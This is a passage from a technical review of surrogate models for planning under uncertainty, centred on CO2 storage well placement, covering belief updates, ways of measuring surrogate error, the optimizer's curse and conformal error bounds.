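The planner is POMCPOW, a variant of POMCP for continuous actions and observations. POMCP creates a new branch of the search tree for each distinct observation. No two continuous observations are the same, so every simulation starts its own branch and no branch collects enough particles to represent a belief. POMCPOW allows only about $kN^{\alpha}$ different observations after $N$ simulations of an action. Once it reaches this limit, it reuses an existing observation and weights the simulated state by how well it fits that observation. It limits the number of actions in a similar way.

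Wang and colleagues ran 100 simulations per decision, with $k = 2$ for actions, $k = 5$ for observations and $\alpha = 0.7$ for both. The limit on actions is then $2 \times 100^{0.7}$, or about 50 well locations, which leaves an average of two simulations for each. Even if all 100 simulations tried the same location, the limit on observations would be about 126, so the search would never reach it. If the software applied the settings as published, every simulated reading got its own branch, and the search never planned a second well in response to a reading. It would have scored each location by letting a default policy place the remaining wells.

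This matters most for the monitoring well, whose only benefit is information. This kind of search does not count the better decisions that information makes possible in the well's value, unless the default policy uses the readings. The well can still improve the outcome, because its real readings change the belief before the next decision.

More simulations would fix this, and a surrogate that runs a thousand times faster should make them practical. Four decisions with 100 simulated futures each require 400 runs per site, fewer than the 600 that trained the mass networks. For the search alone, planning one site directly on the full simulator might have taken less computation than building the surrogate. The surrogate becomes worthwhile if the planner uses it for many sites, for much larger searches or for the belief update.

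### Updating the belief with an ensemble

The belief is an ensemble of porosity maps. When a new well reveals the porosity at one point, the program generates maps that match all the measured values. It then adjusts these maps to fit the saturation history at the monitoring well, using a method called ensemble smoother with multiple data assimilation. In its standard form, the adjustment of map $\phi_j$ is

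$$\phi_j \leftarrow \phi_j + C_{\phi d}\left(C_{dd} + \alpha C_D\right)^{-1}\left(d + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon_j - d_j\right)$$

Here $d$ is the measured history, $d_j$ is the history that a flow simulation predicts for map $j$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is a random draw of measurement noise. The matrix $C_{\phi d}$ describes how porosity and predicted readings vary together across the ensemble, $C_{dd}$ is the covariance of the predicted readings, and $C_D$ is the covariance of the measurement noise. Suppose maps with a porous channel near the well tend to predict that gas will arrive early. If the gas arrives earlier than a map predicted, the update makes the rock in that area of the map more porous. If it arrives later, the update makes the rock there less porous. A map whose prediction was about right hardly changes. The factor $\alpha$ (unrelated to the planner's setting) inflates the noise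 so that each adjustment is small. The program repeats the adjustment several times, with values of $\alpha$ chosen so that the data count only once in total.

The ensemble method adjusts the maps instead of reweighting a fixed set, so it avoids the particle filter's loss of variety. However, it is exact only if the readings depend linearly on the porosity and all the distributions are Gaussian. Gas that stays behind a barrier until it spills over the top breaks the linearity assumption.

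Every adjustment needs a new flow simulation for each map. Wang and colleagues do not say whether MRST or the surrogate ran these simulations. If the surrogate ran them, its errors affected the belief as well as the search.

### Results on ten aquifers

Wang and colleagues compared the planner with random placement and with locations experts chose using their knowledge of the geology and flow. In one representative aquifer, 71.2% of the gas escaped with random placement, 16.3% with the experts' locations and 0.2% with the planner's. Across ten aquifers with different porosity maps, the planner's wells let 87% less gas escape than the experts' and trapped 4% more.

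They also varied the monitoring. One version had no monitoring well, and another replaced it with seismic surveys, which they imitated by blurring the true saturation map. The table shows averages over the ten aquifers, with masses in megatonnes:

| Monitoring | Return (± standard error) | Trapped | Free | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1,263 ± 485 | 30.5 | 26.9 | 1.6 |
| Monitoring well | −594 ± 368 | 30.9 | 27.2 | 0.9 |
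| Seismic surveys | −476 ± 158 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 0.8 |

The monitoring well appears to add 669 points. If the two averages were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 609, so ten aquifers are too few to establish the benefit. Comparing the two versions on each aquifer might give a clearer answer, but Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison. The reward also leaves out the cost of wells and surveys, which biases the result towards more monitoring.

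All three average returns in the table are negative. Injecting nothing would score zero under the study's reward function, which is better than any of them, but the planner could only choose well locations. With the monitoring well, the trapped and free gas together contribute about 282 points, and an escape of 0.28 megatonnes cancels that gain. The plans leaked three times that much on average. Either the penalty is higher than an operator would really want, or the planner needed an option to stop injecting at most of these sites.

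The penalty also sets no limit on the probability of a serious leak, so a plan can accept a small chance of a large escape if it traps enough gas in the other cases. Wang and colleagues report average masses but not how many of the ten aquifers leaked. The standard error of 368 across ten cases implies that individual returns had a standard deviation of about 1,160 points. Nearly all of that variation must come from escaped gas, at 1,000 points per megatonne. The escaped mass averaged 0.9 megatonnes and cannot be negative, so with this much variation, at least one aquifer must have lost about 2 megatonnes or more. A regulator would want to know about a leak that large but could not identify it from the average mass or the average return.

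### Surrogate error compared with the leak

To see how much accuracy matters, Wang and colleagues trained a second, less accurate surrogate. They give the size of the training sets as 12,000 for the accurate version and 1,700 for the other. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 600 runs mentioned above, but 600 runs with 20 time points each would make exactly 12,000. The table gives the root mean squared errors of both versions against MRST in megatonnes, next to the average masses under the monitoring-well plans:

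| | Error, accurate version | Error, less accurate version | Average mass under the plans | Accurate version's error in reward points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped | 1.1 | 1.8 | 30.9 | 11 |
| Free | 1.8 | 2.8 | 27.2 | 1.8 |
| Escaped | 2.3 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 2,300 |

The accurate surrogate's error for trapped gas is about 4% of the average mass. The surrogate is least accurate for escaped gas, where its error is two and a half times the average mass. The reward function multiplies the mass of escaped gas by 1,000, and this term almost entirely determines the return.

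The errors are averages over a test set, which may include badly placed wells that lose tens of megatonnes. They could be smaller for good plans, where little gas comes near an exit, but Wang and colleagues report no separate figure. Even with an error of 2.3 megatonnes, the surrogate can reject very poor locations. The 87% reduction implies that the experts' wells lost about 7 megatonnes on average, roughly 6 more than the planner's 0.9. The typical error is well below that difference, but well above the 0.7-megatonne difference between losses without a monitoring well (1.6) and with one (0.9).

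Wang and colleagues conclude that planning with the more accurate surrogate led to much safer and more effective decisions. Their plot shows higher returns, but each curve smooths just ten results, and they give no average for the less accurate version. As evidence, they report a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 42.25 between the two distributions of returns. That is impossible, because the measure ranges from 0 for identical distributions to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, or to 1 with base-2 logarithms. The value must come from a miscalculation or a different measure, so it doesn't indicate how large the improvement was.

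### Which model produced the final returns

The strength of all these results depends on whether the full simulator or the surrogate computed the final returns, and Wang and colleagues do not say which. They state that MRST generated all the training and test datasets, but only when describing how they trained the networks, so this may not cover the ten planning cases.

If MRST computed the returns, the comparison with the experts is a real but small test of planning on a surrogate. If the surrogate computed them, the planner had an advantage over the experts, because it chose locations where the surrogate predicted little escape and the same surrogate then scored them. Suppose 50 candidate plans would each lose 7 megatonnes, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.3 megatonnes. The plan with the lowest predicted loss would then appear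 to lose less than 2 megatonnes. Real errors for neighbouring locations are similar, which weakens the effect, but this selection alone could produce a large part of the reported improvement.

The fidelity experiment has the same problem. If each surrogate scored its own plans, differences in scoring, as well as in the plans, could explain the shift in returns. Checking the random, expert and planned wells, with every variant of monitoring and accuracy, would have taken about 60 simulator runs, a tenth of the number used to train the mass networks. Wang and colleagues advise operators to validate any such plan with a more accurate model before using it.

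### The earlier spillpoint model

Corso and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, had avoided the computation that flow simulation requires in another way. Their 2022 model reduces the reservoir to a two-dimensional cross-section and models only buoyancy. Three parameters set the shape of the upper surface, which has a high central dome, smaller domes at the sides and an overall slope, and a fourth sets the porosity.

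Once the dome above the well is full, further gas spills over its lowest edge, the spillpoint, into the next dome uphill. If two neighbouring domes are both full, the program merges them. The cross-section has a fault at each end, and any gas that spills into either fault counts as leaked.

The model is fast enough for thousands of simulations, but it can represent only leaks from overfilling. It leaves out the possibility that injection pressure cracks the caprock or reopens a fault, although Corso and colleagues list both among the real dangers. A plan that never leaks in the spillpoint model could therefore still leak in the ground. Corso and colleagues planned and tested on the same model, so their experiment compares planners and belief updates but does not measure how much the simplified physics degrades the plans.

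In that experiment, a rule-based policy took measurements every three steps and injected only while its current belief ruled out a leak. It used 82% of the available storage, three times as much as the cautious planner that never leaked, but it leaked in one of the ten reservoirs. Its belief had probably ruled out the true reservoir by mistake, and a strict safety rule gives no protection against that error. Unlike Wang and colleagues' planner, all the policies in the 2022 model could end the project, and the cautious planner's average return was slightly positive, at 2.24. Moss and colleagues later planned on the same spillpoint problem with an explicit limit on the failure probability.

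### Newer surrogates and their own uncertainty

Other groups have built surrogates for larger and more realistic sites. In *Real-time High-resolution CO2 Geological Storage Prediction using Nested Fourier Neural Operators*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2022) extended Fourier operators to detailed three-dimensional models with varying rock and well layouts. Gege Wen also worked on the well-placement study.

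Chandra and colleagues, most of them at Shell and NVIDIA, modelled 1,000 years after injection in a sloping reservoir 100 kilometres long. They trained their networks on 10,330 simulator runs and tested them on 2,593. A prediction took 0.18 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 30,000 processor-seconds for the simulator. Generating the data and training the networks took about 109,000 hours of computing, while screening one site with 20,000 direct simulations would take about 169,000. The surrogate therefore saves only about a third of the total computing time for one site, despite being a hundred thousand times faster per prediction, but the saving grows with each further site.

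They also tested a way to recognise unreliable predictions, by training four networks with slightly different settings and comparing how far each predicted the gas would spread. The networks disagreed most where the errors were largest, so an operator can run the cases with the most disagreement through the full simulator and add the results to the training data. The check can miss errors that all four networks share, and they may well share some because they learned from the same simulations.

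Han and Durlofsky (2026), in *Multimodal Auto-regressive Transformer Surrogate for Modeling Variable Operations and Quantifying Uncertainty*, modelled three stacked aquifers connected by two faults. The permeability of the faults is unknown, so the gas may or may not rise into the shallower layers. This is a more realistic version of the sealed-or-leaky question in the caprock example. Their surrogate accepts changes in the injection rates and in the depth at which each well is open. After training on 4,000 simulator runs, it had a median error of 0.028 in saturation and median relative errors between 0.2% and 5% for the other quantities, which include pressure and the total and mobile masses of gas. These medians don't show how large the worst errors were. The planned injection is 100 megatonnes, so even a 1% error in the total is 1 megatonne, about as much gas as escapes in total under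 Wang and colleagues' plans.

The uncertainty in Han and Durlofsky's title is mainly about geology. They ran the surrogate inside a Markov chain Monte Carlo procedure, which draws geological models in proportion to how well they fit the monitoring data. In a test with a simulated "true" site, this considerably narrowed the range of possible fault permeabilities. The resulting range represents the geological uncertainty that remains after using the data, but an error in the surrogate can shift it.

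Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Brownian Bridge Augmented Surrogate Simulation and Injection Planning for Geological CO2 Storage*, trained an injection planner and a surrogate that predicts the benefit of an injection step and a compressed description of the next reservoir state. Because they expect reservoirs to change gradually, they trained the surrogate so that these descriptions follow a nearly straight path from the start of a reservoir's history to its end. They report better predictions and plans than earlier methods on several datasets. The assumption of gradual change is reasonable for pressure spreading through rock but risky for leaks. A fault that opens under pressure, or a dome that starts to overflow, changes the outcome abruptly, and a surrogate trained to represent change as gradual may miss it. The surrogate also predicts single values without a margin of error.

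A more general approach adds tested error margins to a trained operator. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) develops the theory for a method that starts from the network's estimate of its error. On simulator runs held back from training, the method divides the actual error by the estimated one, then widens the estimates until they cover a chosen share of the runs, such as 95%. The usual guarantee for this kind of method applies to new cases drawn in the same way as the held-back runs, but a planner searches for wells with unusually low predicted escape. A margin that covers 95% of randomly placed wells may therefore cover far fewer of the wells that the planner chooses.

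## Measuring the surrogate's error

A builder can compare a surrogate with the full simulator at four levels: the quantities they predict, the probabilities they give to each outcome, the resulting beliefs, and the planner's decisions. A surrogate can look accurate at one level and fail at the next. The table shows this for the caprock surrogate, which puts the alarm probability for a leaky reservoir at 0.99 instead of 0.9.

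| Level | Result for the caprock surrogate | What the measurement can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted quantities | $R^2$ of 0.986 for the alarm probability | Large errors in rare cases |
| Probability distributions | Total variation of 0.18 if leaky, 0 if sealed | How strongly a rare observation changes the belief |
| Belief | Leak probability after a quiet test of 0.12% instead of 1.22% | Whether the error changes the action |
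| Decision | Injection at a risk above the 1% limit | Errors that matter only under another limit or reward |

Measurements further down the table are closer to what the operator cares about. They usually take more work, and their results hold for fewer tasks.

### Errors in predicted quantities

The root mean squared error of $n$ predictions $\hat{y}_i$ is $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$, where $y_i$ is the full simulator's result for the same inputs. It requires only paired runs and has the same units as the prediction. The caprock surrogate's alarm probability is exactly right for sealed reservoirs and 0.09 too high for leaky ones, which are a tenth of the total. Its root mean squared error is therefore $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.09^2}$, or 0.028, and its $R^2$ score is 0.986 out of 1, so many builders would accept the surrogate.

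An average over time steps can hide errors in the same way. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) studied models that predict the next frames of an Atari game from recent frames and a list of actions. They had each model predict 60 steps, replaced some predicted steps with the real ones, and measured how much of the error in the total reward disappeared. The steps around a score or the end of a game had slightly lower pixel errors than the rest, but replacing only those steps removed a median of 70% of the reward error across 44 combinations of model and game. Replacing the same number of random steps removed 17%, and replacing the steps with the largest pixel errors removed 15%.

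Some of the models had failed to draw the event. In the game Freeway, a deterministic model drew only 9% of the scoring events in a recognisable form. A diffusion model trained on the same data drew 94% of them and cut the reward error by three quarters. The opposite failure also occurs. In Boxing, one model predicted an average total reward of 6.67 when the true figure was 2.31, and most of that error came from ordinary steps. A builder who cares about leaks should therefore count both the leaks that a surrogate misses and the false ones it predicts.

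### Distances between probability distributions

When outcomes are random, the builder has to compare whole distributions. Let $p(o)$ be the full model's probability density for an outcome $o$ and $q(o)$ the surrogate's. The total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \int |p(o) - q(o)|\,do$$

When the outcomes are countable, a sum replaces the integral. For a leaky reservoir, the distance is $|0.9 - 0.99| + |0.1 - 0.01| = 0.18$. Half of this, 0.09, is the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any event. Kara and Yüksel equivalently define the distance as the largest possible difference between the two models' averages of a function that stays between −1 and 1. Rewards are usually bounded too, so total variation is a natural starting point for bounds on a plan's value.

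The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the self-improving simulator uses to check its predictor, compares the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(o)\log\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}\,do$$

It is infinite if the surrogate rules out something that can happen in the full model, and its value depends on the order of the two models. For a leaky reservoir it is 0.144 from the full model to the surrogate and 0.071 in the other direction. Pinsker's inequality turns either value into a limit on total variation:

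$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A divergence of 0.144 limits total variation to at most 0.54, three times its actual value. Total variation is the same in both directions, so the builder can also use the divergence in the other direction, 0.071, which lowers the limit to 0.38. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues point out that many networks learn by minimising an estimate of this divergence, so training should also reduce total variation. They describe total variation as bounded by the divergence, but the bound requires the square root. In the caprock example, total variation is 0.18, which is larger than the divergence of 0.144.

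The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each model with their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

It is symmetric and stays finite even if one model rules out what the other allows. The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. It treats the two distributions as piles of sand and gives the smallest average distance that someone would have to move the sand to turn one pile into the other:

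$$W_1(p,q) = \inf_{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\eta}\,|x-y|$$

Here $\eta$ ranges over all ways of pairing outcomes $x$ from one model with outcomes $y$ from the other. The table gives each measure for a leaky reservoir, counting an alarm as 1 and a quiet test as 0 for the Wasserstein distance:

| Measure | Possible range | Leaky reservoir | What a direct estimate needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 2 | 0.18 | Samples and densities from both models |
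| Kullback-Leibler, full model to surrogate | 0 to infinity | 0.144 | Samples from the full model, densities from both |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to 0.69 | 0.022 | Samples and densities from both models |
| Wasserstein | 0 upwards, in units of the outcome | 0.09 | Samples from both models |

A full simulator often produces samples but no densities. The builder can then average $-\log q(o)$ over the simulator's samples, where $q$ is the surrogate's density. This average estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence plus the full simulator's entropy. The entropy is unknown but the same for every surrogate, so the builder can use the average to tell which of two surrogates is closer to the full simulator, but not how close it is.

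For deterministic models, only the Wasserstein distance is informative. If the full simulator predicts a pressure of 20.0 megapascals and the surrogate predicts 20.1, total variation is 2, its maximum, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. The Wasserstein distance is easy to estimate for a single quantity: sort equal numbers of samples from both models and average the absolute differences between values of the same rank. The number of samples needed grows very quickly as quantities are added. Even when the distance is small, the two models' predictions can fall on opposite sides of a sharp threshold. If the caprock cracks at 20.05 megapascals, the surrogate predicts a failure and the full simulator does not.

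Total variation has a similar problem with images. Suppose the pixels have independent, normally distributed noise, and a surrogate camera model shifts each pixel's brightness by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The total variation is 0.08 for one pixel but 1.997 for a 64-by-64-pixel image. A person would see no difference between the images, but a bound based on total variation would be useless.

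### Estimating total variation from samples

The integral in the definition of total variation rarely has a formula, so Lev-Yehudi and colleagues estimate it by sampling. For each sample, the program picks one of the two models with equal probability and draws an observation from it. It then averages over $N$ such observations:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TV}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{2\,|p(o_j) - q(o_j)|}{p(o_j) + q(o_j)}$$

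The published formula omits the division by $N$. The estimator is correct on average because the observations have density $(p+q)/2$, which cancels the denominator:

$$\int \frac{p+q}{2}\cdot\frac{2\,|p-q|}{p+q}\,do = \int |p-q|\,do$$

In the caprock example, the mixture produces an alarm with probability 0.945, and each alarm contributes $0.18/1.89$, or 0.095. A quiet test has probability 0.055 and contributes $0.18/0.11$, or 1.64. Weighted by these probabilities, the contributions average 0.18, as they should.

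Drawing from both models matters because the surrogate alone would rarely produce the observations on which it is wrong. One could estimate the same distance by averaging $|p/q - 1|$ over samples from the surrogate, but only 1% of those would be quiet tests. In 100 samples there is a 37% chance of seeing none, and the estimate is then 0.09, half the true value. Sampling from the mixture reduces the chance of seeing none to 0.3%. Each term in the mixture estimate lies between 0 and 2, so its standard error is at most $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.01 with 10,000 samples.

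If the program can't evaluate both densities at every sampled observation, the builder can instead train a classifier to tell which model produced an observation. The best possible classifier is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV}/4$, which is 54.5% for a leaky reservoir. A classifier that reaches 54.5% on fresh samples is therefore evidence of a distance of at least 0.18. A classifier that does no better than chance doesn't show that the surrogate is accurate, because a better classifier might exist.

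Lev-Yehudi and colleagues compute the distance before planning starts, at states spread evenly over the whole space. In their navigation test, the states they kept were all in the well-lit area where the two models differed, and the distance at those states was between 0.07 and 0.12. These local values are more useful than a single average because the planner can look up the error in the places a plan would visit.

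### Errors in the belief

The simplest check is to run both models' belief updates on the same actions and observations and compare the results. However, the total variation between the two beliefs can be small even when the surrogate's belief is badly wrong. After a quiet test, it is 0.022. After an alarm, the leak probabilities are 50% and 52%, and the total variation is 0.048. By this measure the error after the alarm is worse, although it has no effect on the decision, while the error after the quiet test leads to an unsafe injection.

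Ratios of probabilities give the right order. Kara and Yüksel describe the Hilbert metric, which divides one belief by the other in each state and takes the logarithm of the largest ratio over the smallest. With two states, this is the difference between the two beliefs' log odds. It is $\log 10$, or 2.3, after a quiet test and $\log 1.1$, or 0.1, after an alarm. For an observation model, the corresponding check looks for observations whose probabilities differ greatly between the two models in some states but not in others.

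Whether an error in the belief lasts depends on the dynamics. Kara and Yüksel review a result for an observer who has the correct models but starts from a wrong belief. On average, the total variation between the observer's belief and the correct one shrinks at each step by at least the factor

$$\alpha = (1 - \delta_T)(2 - \delta_Z)$$

if $\alpha$ is below 1. The overlap $\delta_T$ is 1 if the next state has the same distribution whatever the current state, and 0 if two states can lead to entirely different ones. The overlap $\delta_Z$ describes the observations in the same way. The result also requires that the wrong belief hasn't ruled out any state that is really possible. A surrogate adds a new error at every update, but if each one adds at most $\varepsilon$ on average, the total stays below about $\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)$.

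The caprock never changes, so $\delta_T$ is 0. The overlap of the test results is $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$, and $\alpha$ is 1.8. The result therefore gives no assurance for a fixed geological unknown. It is better suited to a robot whose motion is noisy, where old information soon stops mattering.

A calibration check does not require densities. The builder simulates many cases with the full simulator, updates the belief in each case with the surrogate, and groups the cases by the resulting leak probability. In 1,000 cases with a quiet test, the caprock surrogate predicts about one leak, but about 12 of the reservoirs leak. That discrepancy is too large to be due to chance. It would be harder to notice if all the tests were pooled, because the surrogate's average leak probability is close to the correct 10%.

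### Errors in the decision

At the last level, the builder measures how much the surrogate's errors reduce the value of the decision. Suppose again that injecting into a sealed reservoir earns 1 and a leak carries a penalty of 99, which corresponds to a 1% limit. In the surrogate, the policy "test, then inject if the test is quiet" is worth $0.81 - 0.099 = 0.711$. In the full model, it is worth $0.81 - 0.99 = -0.18$. The error in value is 0.89, but the loss from the decision is only 0.18, because not injecting would have earned 0. An error that raised the value of every plan equally would cause no loss, because it would not change which plan is best.

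The same surrogate leads to a wrong decision only if the limit lies between 0.12% and 1.22%. At a limit of 5%, the operator injects after a quiet test with either model, and at 0.1% the operator does not inject with either. A builder who tests only at 5% would conclude that the surrogate is safe to use, but that conclusion could become false if a regulator lowered the limit.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines decision error by ranking. A surrogate is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the true model ranks them in the opposite order. The caprock surrogate is exploitable because it ranks testing and injecting above walking away. The paper proves that some reversed pair nearly always exists when the set of policies is large. If policies may change over time without restriction, the only exceptions are a surrogate that ranks all policies correctly and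 cases where one of the models gives every policy the same value. These proofs cover only problems with a fully visible state and finitely many states and actions. They don't show that a planner will find the reversed pair or that the loss will be large, so the paper also studies a weaker condition that ignores small reversals.

The builder can run the surrogate's chosen plan and several alternatives on the full simulator from the same starting states, then compare their values, failure probabilities and ranking. If an alternative does better, the difference estimates a lower bound on the loss, because an untested plan may do better still.

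### Why average test error misleads

Rare unsafe states carry little weight in an average, as with the self-improving simulator's error estimate. If only one reservoir in a thousand leaked, the average total variation would be 0.00018, even though the surrogate would have the same flaw. The builder should therefore report the error for unsafe states separately.

The score also depends on which states the test set contains. Cestero and colleagues found that surrogates trained on evenly spread states did reasonably well across a wide space but poorly on recorded trajectories, while those trained on trajectories did poorly across the wide space. Testing each surrogate only on states drawn the same way as its training set would have hidden both problems. A new plan may also lead to states that neither kind of data contains.

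Even a test set with the right states can't measure the error introduced by choosing the plan with the highest estimate. Suppose ten plans have the same true value, and the surrogate's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is too high by an average of 1.54. With 100 plans, the average overestimate is 2.51. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, using an example with three equal options and an average overestimate of 0.85.

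The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give an average overestimate of 0.54 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they lie three standard deviations apart. The best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. When plans are nearly tied, picking the wrong one loses little reward, but the estimate for the chosen plan is still too high. That matters if the operator must show that the plan's failure probability is below a limit.

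Selection overstates the gain less when plans share errors. If the errors of every pair of plans have a correlation of 0.75, the figure of 1.54 halves. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove a limit for the worst case, where the errors favour the chosen plan as much as possible. The limit holds for any distribution of errors. If the errors across $N$ plans have standard deviation $\sigma$, selecting one of them can overstate the gain over an average plan by at most $\sigma\sqrt{N-1}$, which is three standard deviations for ten plans and about 16 for 256.

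### The selection effect in published planners

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested the effect by executing a planner's current plan after each round of search. The planner samples 300 action sequences per round, keeps the 30 that the learned model rates best, and samples the next round near them. On a navigation task with 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model's predicted cost kept falling. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them.

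Simple safeguards did little. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of problems lost on the navigation task from 52% to 37%. It made no difference on a robot arm task, where the bad plans combined ordinary actions in ways the model mispredicted. The predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones barely better than chance, and scores for how unusual the predictions were did only slightly better. A more effective check used a small network to infer actions from the predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. It raised the success rate on the navigation task from 39% to 76%. Part of the problem on that task came from wrong position labels in the training data, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other models.

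Bakshi and Bose found a similar decline with a learned reward model. They planned on the true dynamics, so every failure came from the reward. For a robot that opens a drawer, the reward model ranked held-out pairs of recordings correctly 88% of the time, but its correlation with the true reward on the planner's candidate plans was 0.07. A harder search reduced the true return from 707 to 504, while the same search with a perfect reward model reached 1,090. The decline persisted when they learned the dynamics too. On a task with a sliding window, however, searching improved the return for every amount of training data.

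Other studies found smaller errors. Younger compared the return that the learned model predicted for each executed plan with the return the plan earned. Every planner overestimated the return by about 2 points, and by roughly 2.5 with the longest planning horizon. Some of this optimism was by design, since the long-run value estimate leans towards good outcomes. A planner that added gradient-based optimisation was no more optimistic than one that only sampled. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences on one simulated balancing task, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step kept them small. Neither would help much when a reservoir operator has to choose a well location that will be used for decades.

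More training data from the planner's own attempts can repair some of the damage. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model predicted that a robot gripper would pick up a cube even when it had missed. Retraining on runs collected with the planner, including its failures, raised the success rate on the harder version of the task from 83% to 89% for one model and from 67% to 85% for another. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on the planner's own trajectories, and the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834.

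The builder can also measure the surrogate's accuracy on the plans the search considers. Bakshi and Bose take 100 pairs of candidate plans and count the share $c$ that the surrogate puts in the right order. If the plans' true and predicted values are jointly normal, their correlation is $\sin(\pi(c - \tfrac{1}{2}))$. A surrogate that orders 70% of the pairs correctly has a correlation of 0.59, and one that orders half of them correctly is useless for choosing among these plans. The test takes at most 200 evaluations on the full simulator, which is practical if a run takes minutes.

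### Error bars with a coverage guarantee

The disagreement within an ensemble of surrogates is a quick but unreliable guide to their error. Among five reward models in Bakshi and Bose's tests, it understated the spread of the true errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Conformal prediction instead sets the margin from actual errors. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) uses the simplest version, split conformal prediction, for physics simulation:

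1. Set aside $n$ full-simulator runs that played no part in training.
2. Compute the surrogate's absolute error on each run and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a coverage of $c$, take the error at position $(n+1)c$, rounded up. Add it to and subtract it from each new prediction.

With 99 held-out runs and a coverage of 95%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same source as the held-out runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it is within the margin at least 95% of the time. This holds for any surrogate and any distribution of errors, but a coverage of 99% requires at least 99 runs, and 99.9% requires at least 999.

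Conformal prediction works on a surrogate that is already trained. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) gives this as a reason to use it for models of the airflow around cars, which take a lot of resources to retrain. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* scales each margin to the estimated error, because a fixed margin is too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones.

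When the surrogate predicts a map, the builder must also decide whether the guarantee covers each block separately or the whole map at once. With a 95% margin for each block of the carbon storage grid, the errors in an average of 2,560 of the 51,200 blocks still fall outside the margin. Calibrating on the largest error in each run covers the whole map but gives a wider margin.

The guarantee is an average over cases, so a margin can meet it and still fail often on rare cases. If one reservoir in ten is leaky, a margin can cover every sealed reservoir and only half of the leaky ones and still reach 95% overall. The builder can calibrate separate margins for leaky and sealed reservoirs and, since the operator doesn't know which kind a new site is, use the wider one.

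If a planner picks the plan with the highest estimate from the ten equally good plans, a margin that covers each plan individually 95% of the time covers the chosen plan only 78% of the time. With 100 such plans, coverage falls to 8%.

One remedy is to calibrate the margin on plans that the planner chooses. The builder draws 99 simulated reservoirs, runs the complete planner on each, runs each final plan through the full simulator and compares the escaped gas with the surrogate's prediction. The errors that set the margin then include the selection effect. If the surrogate's prediction is an average over the belief, the margin also covers the uncertainty about the geology, so it may be wide. The margin holds for the next reservoir drawn in the same way, as long as the planner's settings don't change. Giving the planner more search time requires a new calibration, because a longer search can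 find plans with larger errors.

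## From model error to a bound on the plan's value

A calibrated margin is valid only while the planner keeps choosing plans in the same way. Another approach is to measure the surrogate's error at each state and calculate how much these errors can change a policy's value. The result holds for every policy at once, so it covers the one the planner picked for its high predicted value.

Lev-Yehudi and colleagues prove such a bound for a surrogate observation model $\hat{Z}$ that replaces the full observation model $Z$. The transition model, the rewards and the starting belief stay the same. Let $D(s)$ be the total variation distance between the observation distributions that $Z$ and $\hat{Z}$ give at state $s$.

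### Deriving the bound

Under a fixed policy that gives an action for every history, the probability of a complete simulated run is the product of the prior, the transition probabilities and the observation probabilities. The same history leads to the same action in both models, so only the observation probabilities differ.

The proof switches from the surrogate to the full model one observation at a time. Suppose there are $H$ steps to come. Let mixture $k$ be a model in which the surrogate produces the first $k$ observations and the full model produces the rest. Mixture $H$ is then the surrogate and mixture 0 is the full model. Mixtures $t$ and $t-1$ differ only in the observation at step $t$:

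1. All earlier observations come from the surrogate in both mixtures, so the state $s_t$ has the same distribution in both.
2. At that state, the two distributions of the observation are a distance $D(s_t)$ apart.
3. All later observations come from the full model in both. Whatever the observation at step $t$ is, the discounted rewards from that step onward add up to something between $-G_t$ and $G_t$.
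4. The values of the two mixtures therefore differ by at most $G_t$ times the average of $D(s_t)$.

Adding up the $H$ differences gives

$$\left|V^{\pi}_{Z}(b) - V^{\pi}_{\hat{Z}}(b)\right| \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} G_t\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{Z}}\left[D(s_t)\right]$$

The expectation is an average over runs in the surrogate, so a planner can estimate it without running the full observation model. Beliefs do not appear in the formula because the expected reward under the belief, averaged over histories, equals the average reward over the states visited in those runs. This requires rewards that depend only on the state and the action, so the bound does not cover a planner that is rewarded directly for reducing its uncertainty.

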